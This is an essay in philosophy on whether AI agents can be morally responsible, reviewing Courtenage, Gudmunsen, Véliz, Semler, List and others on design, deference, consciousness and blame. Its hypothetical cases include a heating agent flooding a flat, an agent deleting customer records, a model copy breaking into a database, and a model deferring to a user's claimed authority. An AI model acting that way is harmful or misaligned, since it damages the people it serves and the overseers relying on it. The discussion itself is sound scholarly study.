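In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) argues that every designed machine is in the position of a person whom somebody has secretly manipulated. He distinguishes limiting what a person can do from controlling how she chooses. Suppose a man secretly arranges things so that you can only act in ways that harm your colleague. If you freely decide to empty the colleague's bank account, you may still be responsible. But if the man tampers with your mind so that you can't conceive of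 doing anything except harm, you aren't responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane uses the term "covert nonconstraining control" for this kind of manipulation, in which the victim does what she wants but somebody else has arranged for her to want it.

Courtenage then argues that people make machines to achieve their own goals. To be sure that a machine will achieve those goals, its designers have to determine what it seeks and how it chooses. Courtenage concludes that design affects a machine as covert control affects a person, and permanently excuses the machine from responsibility.

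People design companies too, and Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible. He explains that a company's will depends partly on its members' wills, which the founders didn't design. For example, a board can rewrite the company's articles because its members have come to care about the environment. A machine has users and developers, but they aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't become the machine's.

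He also considers a machine that can rewrite its own code. It would have to judge each change by standards that came from the original design, so he thinks it could never escape its manipulation. But a teenager who questions her upbringing also begins with standards she got from it. If starting with such standards makes the machine's revisions unfree, it seems to make hers unfree as well.

The comparison with covert control doesn't fit all present systems well. Claude's training draws on its published constitution, so the values in that document aren't hidden from the model. Anthropic also admits that the design doesn't give it the assurance Courtenage describes. But this unpredictability doesn't amount to self-government, because a system can depart from its designers' intentions without deciding anything for itself.

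### Rules, rewards and principles

Makers can influence a machine in ways that leave it more or less to work out for itself. The developer of the heating agent could add a software rule that blocks any command to switch off the heating in freezing weather. She would then have made the decision in advance, and nobody would credit the agent with protecting the pipes.

She could instead reward good behaviour in training, for example by letting the model manage simulated flats and scoring it on low bills and undamaged pipes. She would choose how to score the model, but not exactly what it learned from the scores. It might learn to avoid damage in general, or only the kinds the simulation checks for. If it later flooded a real flat, she wouldn't have chosen the disposition that caused the flood, although she chose the training that produced that disposition.

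Or she could teach the model general principles, such as taking care of other people's property, and explain the reasons for them. The model would then have to work out for itself that frost matters. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this kind of teaching can carry over to situations very unlike those in training. It is also the method most like a good education, in which parents who teach their daughter to be honest don't decide what she will say to her boss twenty years later.

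Courtenage concedes that a design might be abstract enough to leave a machine responsible. He imagines a robot whose only instruction is to make people happy by being happy itself. It starts with a general definition of happiness and must learn the rest from happy people. He thinks there may be a threshold below which a design's influence is too weak to excuse the machine. He compares this with Michael Garnett's view that we can be free enough to be responsible even though others, such as our teachers, have influenced us. But Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold lies or what we should measure to find it.

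Whether an agent can examine a value and reject it for good reasons seems to matter more than how general its instructions are. The brainwashers gave Beth only a ranking of values and left her to decide which papers to write, yet Mele says she isn't autonomous. A general value can influence someone more than a rule against opening one folder, because the value affects almost everything she does. Parents who teach a faith and welcome questions leave their child freer than parents who teach the same faith and punish doubt. By this standard, general principles leave a machine freer only if it can also question them. Developers have good reason to be cautious about allowing that, since a system that revises its values might revise them for the worse.

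In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) proposes a causal test instead. He argues that an agent isn't autonomous in an action if the action's "causal source", the earlier cause with the most stable connection to it, is something somebody else did. If engineers program a robot to fire at anything that moves, their programming is plausibly the source of its shots. A mother's lesson about honesty has a much less stable connection to what her daughter says on a given day. Gudmunsen concludes that most designed systems aren't autonomous, but that engineers might create autonomous ones by letting them evolve.

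This test gives plausible results for the robot and the daughter, but it depends heavily on whether a cause is a person. Two machines might have the same values and the same ability to question them, one because engineers trained it and the other because it evolved in a simulation. It would be odd if only the second could be responsible. Natalie's case raises the same doubt, because many people would excuse her even though nobody caused the storm.

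### Repeating other people's judgements

Gudmunsen raises a related problem, which philosophers call moral deference. In an example from Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes this without thinking further. Many philosophers think something is amiss here, but they disagree about what. Eleanor may not understand why eating meat is wrong, or her new belief may not express her own character. Others think the only trouble is that it's hard to know whose moral judgement to trust.

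Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine whose database of human moral decisions covers almost every situation. To act, it finds a past case that matches the present one in all relevant respects and does what the human did. He argues that it responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, because it copies people who were responding to them. But he suggests that if deference undermines autonomy, as some philosophers hold, the machine isn't responsible, since its actions don't come from any values of its own.

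He may overestimate the machine's ability to respond to reasons. He admits that it might not be able to identify or understand them. In his example of a hostage negotiation, the machine could copy a cautious negotiator until the hostage-taker refused to surrender, then copy an aggressive one and plan to storm the building. A person might have a reason for changing tactics this way, but the machine would only have found a different negotiator to copy. It therefore seems to lack the understandable pattern of responses to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require, so it may fail their test whether or not it is autonomous.

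Gudmunsen thinks many real systems defer as well, including those that learn from human feedback and perhaps language models. But a language model has learned general patterns and can give a verdict on a case that nobody has written about, rather than looking up a past decision and repeating it. Children also learn morality largely from other people's approval and disapproval, and philosophers who object to deference usually make an exception for them. We expect a child to eventually be able to explain a principle she learned from her teachers, apply it to new cases and notice when a teacher breaks it.

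We could look for the same abilities in a model. We would have some evidence that it was judging a case, rather than deferring to the user, if it kept a sound moral verdict when the user claimed to be a professor of ethics but revised it when the user mentioned a morally relevant fact.

### The maker's share

Holding a machine responsible for a harm doesn't have to reduce its makers' responsibility, though people sometimes talk as if there were a fixed amount to divide. If a woman hires a killer, she and the killer may both be fully to blame for the murder. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1.

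De Marco and Cyr report a related suggestion, that we excuse victims of manipulation because we blame the manipulator and wrongly infer that the victim is innocent. We can test this by imagining that the manipulator, Diana, is insane and not responsible for anything. If her victim, Ernie, still seems innocent, then blaming her isn't why we excuse him.

The accounts of design differ about who is responsible for what. A Kantian would presumably say that if a machine had a free will, the break-in would be entirely its own deed, and its makers would be responsible for building or releasing it carelessly. On the same view, if the machine had no free will, we could impute deeds only to its makers. On Pereboom's argument, the makers are not responsible either, because causes beyond their control shaped their aims too.

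In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) deny that a robot shares responsibility for what it does with a person. They argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. Some philosophers have proposed instead that a person and a robot working together form a hybrid agent, and that the robot bears part of the responsibility for what this agent does. Even if robots bear no responsibility, their makers aren't necessarily responsible for everything they do. The programmers of a system that learns may be unable to control or predict it, so it can seem that nobody is responsible for the harm it causes, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Courtenage also leaves open who is responsible if the machine isn't.

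The gap may be smaller than it looks, because makers can be to blame for releasing a system they knew they couldn't predict. If they took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame for the child's death in Williams's lorry driver story. They might still owe the victims compensation.

Being designed by others may also affect praise and blame differently. In another of Mele's cases, manipulators turn a murderer called Chuck into a kind man, who then does many charitable things. Some philosophers hold that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. They can praise Chuck for his charity, yet excuse a gentle person who kills after manipulators have left him unable to see why killing is wrong. On their view, a well-trained machine could deserve some credit for what it did. A machine whose training had left it unable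 to recognize the relevant reasons would deserve no blame, though its makers might. De Marco and Cyr note that many people would give Chuck no credit either.

If we extend Williams's graded account to machines, we would judge each party by its own control, intention and understanding. The developer's conduct could still indirectly affect the machine's share of the blame. Some philosophers say that Plum is less to blame in Case 1 because the neuroscientists made it harder for him to do the right thing. Similarly, if the developer's training had made the heating agent nearly insensitive to frost warnings, the agent would be less to blame for the flood, supposing it could be blamed at all. The developer would be more to blame if she should have noticed this. Careful testing that found nothing wrong would reduce her share without increasing the agent's.

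## Whether a moral agent must be conscious, and what blame requires

An AI agent might control what it does, understand why it matters and have no excuse based on how it was made, yet lack phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to taste salt. Many people would say that we could no more blame an AI agent without phenomenal consciousness than we could blame a calculator. Some philosophers think a moral agent must be phenomenally conscious. Others think phenomenal consciousness matters only for some of the things we do to wrongdoers, such as punishing them.

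### Respect for the moral law

Schönecker defends a Kantian version of the first view in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection. He thinks feeling has a necessary role in Kant's ethics, despite Kant's reputation for leaving no room for it and the philosopher Edmund Husserl's charge of "an extreme and almost absurd rationalism". On his reading, a person can use reason to work out what the moral law requires, for instance that she may not make a false promise, but she needs the feeling of respect to know that the law binds her. A computer could reach the same verdict about the promise, but without feelings it would not know that it had to comply.

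To support this, Schönecker uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Schönecker thinks a computer with complete information about duty would be in Mary's position before she left the room. He is less convinced by the argument that machines can't think because they have no "I", since a control unit could perhaps combine pieces of information without being aware of itself. But a pain or a pang of conscience can't exist unless someone feels it.

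Bojanowski, in *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist*, rejects this reading of Kant. He agrees that respect makes us feel that the law is obligatory, but argues that we know the law is valid through reason, not feeling, and that respect is the humbling effect this knowledge has on us.

Ware (2015), in *Accessing the Moral Law through Feeling*, makes a similar case against another Kant scholar, Jeanine Grenberg. Kant says that the fact of reason "forces itself" on us, and Grenberg infers that we must receive it through feeling. Ware points out that Kant says the same about the concept of substance. If you set aside everything experience has taught you about a cup, you still can't help thinking of it as a thing with properties, and this necessity isn't a feeling. Kant also says that we become aware of moral laws just as we become aware of theoretical principles, by attending to their necessity.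 In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he discusses moral principles in one chapter and moral feeling two chapters later. One passage favours Grenberg, because in it Kant says that a special kind of feeling reveals the difference between rational and empirical motives.

Bojanowski and Ware seem to have the better reading, but it gives only limited support to the case for machines. Ware still needs feeling to explain how a being with desires can be moved to act by its knowledge of the law. A machine without feelings might know that it ought to keep its promise and not be moved to keep it. Someone could answer that Kant doesn't think every will needs such a feeling, since God's doesn't. Schönecker admits that it is hard to say how a holy will acts for the sake of the law without moral feelings, but he replies that a holy being at least has a will, while a computer has none because its states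 aren't about anything. This reply is close to Keshet's claim that a machine's states have only the meaning people give them, and it needs separate support because it is no longer an argument from feeling.

Even if Schönecker is right about Kant, he also needs the premise that computers have no feelings. He concedes that if minds evolved out of unconscious matter, one could in principle arise in a computer. He thinks this very unlikely, because feeling seems to require great complexity and a computer is primitive compared with a brain or even a single living cell. He sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. A language model is far more complex than a sewing machine, but complexity is weak evidence either way, since the weather is complex too. The model's own reports of feelings are also weak evidence. We can reasonably doubt that present systems feel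 anything, but it is hard to see how anyone could be certain.

Even good evidence that a machine has feelings wouldn't satisfy Schönecker, because he requires respect, a feeling that Kant thinks reason itself produces. A machine might feel pleasure and pain, as a dog does, and still be incapable of respect.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument closer to Hume's than to Kant's. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just like one, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie might give to charity or betray its friends without feeling sympathy or guilt. It could do a great deal of good or harm, as a hurricane can, but she argues that it couldn't be a moral agent because it lacks sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She thinks algorithms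 resemble moral zombies in this respect, although so far they can do only some of the things people do.

Suppose a moral zombie is standing on your foot, and you ask it to move because it is hurting you. It steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. A robot might offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but Véliz thinks the stranger's aching arms would only trigger an instruction. When people consider doing something to someone, they draw on what they have felt to imagine what it would be like for that person, and this helps move them to act or hold back. They needn't have felt exactly the same thing, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But Véliz thinks that for something that has never felt anything, values could only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show how much each one counts.

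Part of Véliz's case fits older software better than language models. She writes that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it one way or another. That is true of a spam filter, but a language model often changes its answer when someone points out a consideration it missed. Véliz could reply that the model has responded to the words and not to the suffering they describe, so this objection doesn't refute her main argument.

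Véliz also expects machines without feelings to make moral mistakes. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry, but would then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and could never foresee every exception. This is a reasonable worry about written rules, and perhaps about training too. But it is a prediction about behaviour, and a moral zombie by definition behaves as well as a person does. If a machine handled new cases as well as we do, Véliz would have to rely entirely on the claim that it didn't understand what it was doing.

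### Agency without experience

In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler argues that moral understanding does not require phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that a moral agent must have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. But she argues that none of the main abilities a moral agent needs has to feel like anything.

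A moral agent must be able to act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, even though the belief may lead you to pack your passport for a trip to Zurich. A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and Semler points out that someone who has never lost anybody can still have the concept of grief. To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice the relevant facts, count them for or against an action and adjust its plans. People often feel the pull of a reason as they do this. But if we learned that a woman had made a series of thoughtful decisions without feeling any pull, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

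Semler borrows Alison Hills's account of moral understanding, in which a person understands why something is wrong if she grasps how that conclusion depends on the reasons for it. We test this much as a teacher tests a student, by asking questions that a memorised answer wouldn't cover. Semler also denies that only feelings could motivate a moral agent. Most philosophers reject the theory that people do everything for their own pleasure. If some people help others simply because it is right, a machine might have a goal that motivated it in the same way.

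Most of Semler's examples involve people who are conscious but lack a particular experience. The man who has never grieved, for instance, has probably been lonely or disappointed. Véliz already allows for such cases, since she requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler would have a stronger case if she could point to a being that had no experiences but plainly understood why cruelty is wrong, but any such example would be controversial.

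Véliz's view has its own difficulty, however. Imagine a machine that could explain why an insult hurts more in front of one's children, predict which remark would hurt someone, and refrain from making it. Véliz could reply that the machine still wouldn't know what being hurt feels like. Even if that is true, it isn't obvious why anyone must know what hurt feels like to know that they shouldn't cause it. Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine raises the same question, because he says it responds to moral reasons even though nothing in the way it works involves feeling.

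Semler argues that present AI systems lack beliefs and desires and have very little moral competence, and she doesn't conclude that they are moral agents. She also distinguishes being able to act wrongly from being accountable for it, and thinks children become able to act wrongly before they become accountable. The usual definition of a moral agent requires both the ability and the accountability.

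Formosa and colleagues explore what would follow if agency didn't require consciousness, though they don't argue that it doesn't. They imagine a toaster that switches on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to protect its user, not because its designers made it do so. A toaster can do too little to count as a moral agent, but a system that could weigh moral principles in many unfamiliar situations might be a limited one. It still might not be a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a moral patient must consciously register that something has promoted or frustrated its interests. A Vulcan who felt neither pleasure nor pain could do this, because he could be aware that somebody had thwarted his plans. A machine with no consciousness could not, so it might be a moral agent without being a moral patient, like Erskine's companies.

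### Companies as a test case

Companies are a useful test because people already blame them, and hardly anyone thinks a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List suggests we can even regard organised groups as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Some philosophers think this happened because the law focused on individual guilt when much of the fault lay in how the company worked. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility.

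List acknowledges that wanting to close a gap doesn't show that there is anyone to blame, just as there may be nobody to blame after a hurricane. He thinks we can hold something responsible only if it can judge what is right and respond to its own judgements, has the information it needs, and controls what it chooses. He doesn't include consciousness among these conditions. A company can make such judgements through its procedures, for instance when an ethics committee reviews its contracts. We can also argue with it. If campaigners tell a clothing firm that its suppliers employ children, the firm can defend itself or change suppliers. List follows Philip Pettit in calling such an organisation "conversable". He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't be conversable too, but he doesn't claim that any machine is yet.

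But a company is full of conscious people. Perhaps the clothing firm responds to the campaigners only because someone on the ethics committee is ashamed of what they have found. List replies that if a company is conversable, it doesn't matter what makes it so. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that companies are responsible, but not to Véliz, because every company we blame has members who can feel. Companies show that the thing we blame needn't be the thing that feels, but they can't show whether something could be responsible if nobody in it felt anything.

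### What we could do to a machine

Response is the hardest of Williams's four elements to separate from feeling. Strawson called feelings such as resentment and indignation reactive attitudes, and contrasted them with the objective attitude, which we take when we see someone as a problem to manage or treat. A nurse takes the objective attitude towards a delirious patient who hits her. Engineers normally take it towards a model that misbehaves, since they look for the fault, retrain the model and test it again.

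People can resent a machine, but resentment expresses a demand for goodwill, so it is appropriate only if the machine can understand that demand. On Russell's amended version of Hume's view, understanding the demand might be enough to make resentment appropriate. If blame is also supposed to make the wrongdoer feel guilty, a machine without feelings can't be a proper target. Semler accepts that responsibility might require the ability to feel guilt and shame, in which case some moral agents would not be responsible for what they do. She adds that, according to Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, even reactive attitudes may not require phenomenal consciousness. A company that admits its fault, compensates the victims and changes its procedures has at least done what guilt usually leads people to do.

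Repair is the easiest response to imagine from a machine. An AI agent that deleted a customer's records could restore them, tell her what had happened and check whether it had made the same mistake elsewhere. It wouldn't need feelings to do any of this. If she had lost money, though, somebody else would have to pay, unless the law let the agent own property.

An apology is more difficult, even though a model can easily write one, because people who apologise usually admit what they did and commit themselves to doing better. A system could keep that commitment only if it had lasting memory, and we could then check whether it took more care the next time without being reminded. Agent-regret is harder still, because a system might return to what it had done, give it weight in later decisions and try to make amends without finding any of this painful.

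Véliz says punishing a robot would be "mere staging", since locking it in a cell can't punish something that doesn't value freedom. Semler agrees that retributive punishment normally has to feel bad to the offender, but thinks frustrating the offender's desires might be enough. A fine seems to punish a company this way, because the company aims at profit and gets less of it, although the company also has owners who feel the loss.

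Copying makes it hard to decide what to blame, whether or not a model can feel. Suppose a thousand copies of a model are running, and one of them breaks into a database. If we blame only that copy, we may be blaming something that stopped running before anyone discovered the break-in. If we blame the model, we seem to blame 999 copies that did nothing. We blame people for what they did, not for what they would have done, so we don't blame a man for his twin's burglary, however alike they are. It might be sensible to withdraw all the copies, since any of them might do the same thing in the same situation, but manufacturers recall cars for the same reason without blaming the cars.

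Retraining resembles the reform that prisons are supposed to achieve, except that a retrained model may have no record of what it did, while a reformed burglar can remember the burglary and be ashamed of it. If the engineers change the model enough, they may have replaced the wrongdoer instead of reforming it. Switching the model off resembles execution, but the engineers can reverse it if they keep a copy of the model's weights.

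These difficulties would remain if the model were conscious. It would be just as hard to decide which copy deserved punishment, and the engineers could seriously wrong the model by choosing badly.

Daniel Tigard proposes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) that we can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. He draws on recent theories in which there is more than one kind of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, distinguishes being answerable for an action, which roughly means being open to a demand to justify it, from being accountable for it. This approach fits AI agents fairly well. We can ask an agent to justify what it did, as long as we test whether it acted on the reasons it gives. We can also correct it, or stop trusting it with certain tasks. It doesn't follow that we can resent it or that it deserves to suffer.

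The risk is that "responsible" will mean very little, since trainers also correct guide dogs and stop trusting some of them. A machine would differ from a guide dog if it changed its behaviour because it understood why its action was wrong. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a machine could understand this without ever having felt anything.

### Who escapes blame

Véliz also worries that if we blame algorithms, the people who design, commission and audit them may escape blame and have less reason to be careful. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV similarly told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

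This is a weak reason to deny that machines could be moral agents, because the claim could be true even if careless manufacturers would like people to believe it. It is a better reason to be cautious about changing the law. A firm might hand its riskiest decisions to an AI system that was legally a person but had almost no money, and then tell the victims to sue the system.

The usual reply is that blaming a machine needn't reduce its makers' share of the blame. List thinks people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems themselves are fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives take it on for them. Either arrangement may also need money or insurance to pay for any harm. Where a system can't be a responsible agent,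 he suggests strict liability may be appropriate, which would make its owners or operators pay even if they had done nothing wrong. He doesn't want "the algorithm did it" to spare anyone the consequences of a harmful decision.

The reply is correct, but people looking for someone to blame often stop when they have found one culprit. The ferry disaster shows that this can happen in either direction, since a search for guilty individuals let the company escape. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by making the company liable whatever the machine's moral standing, as the offence Australia is considering after the Medicare breach would do.
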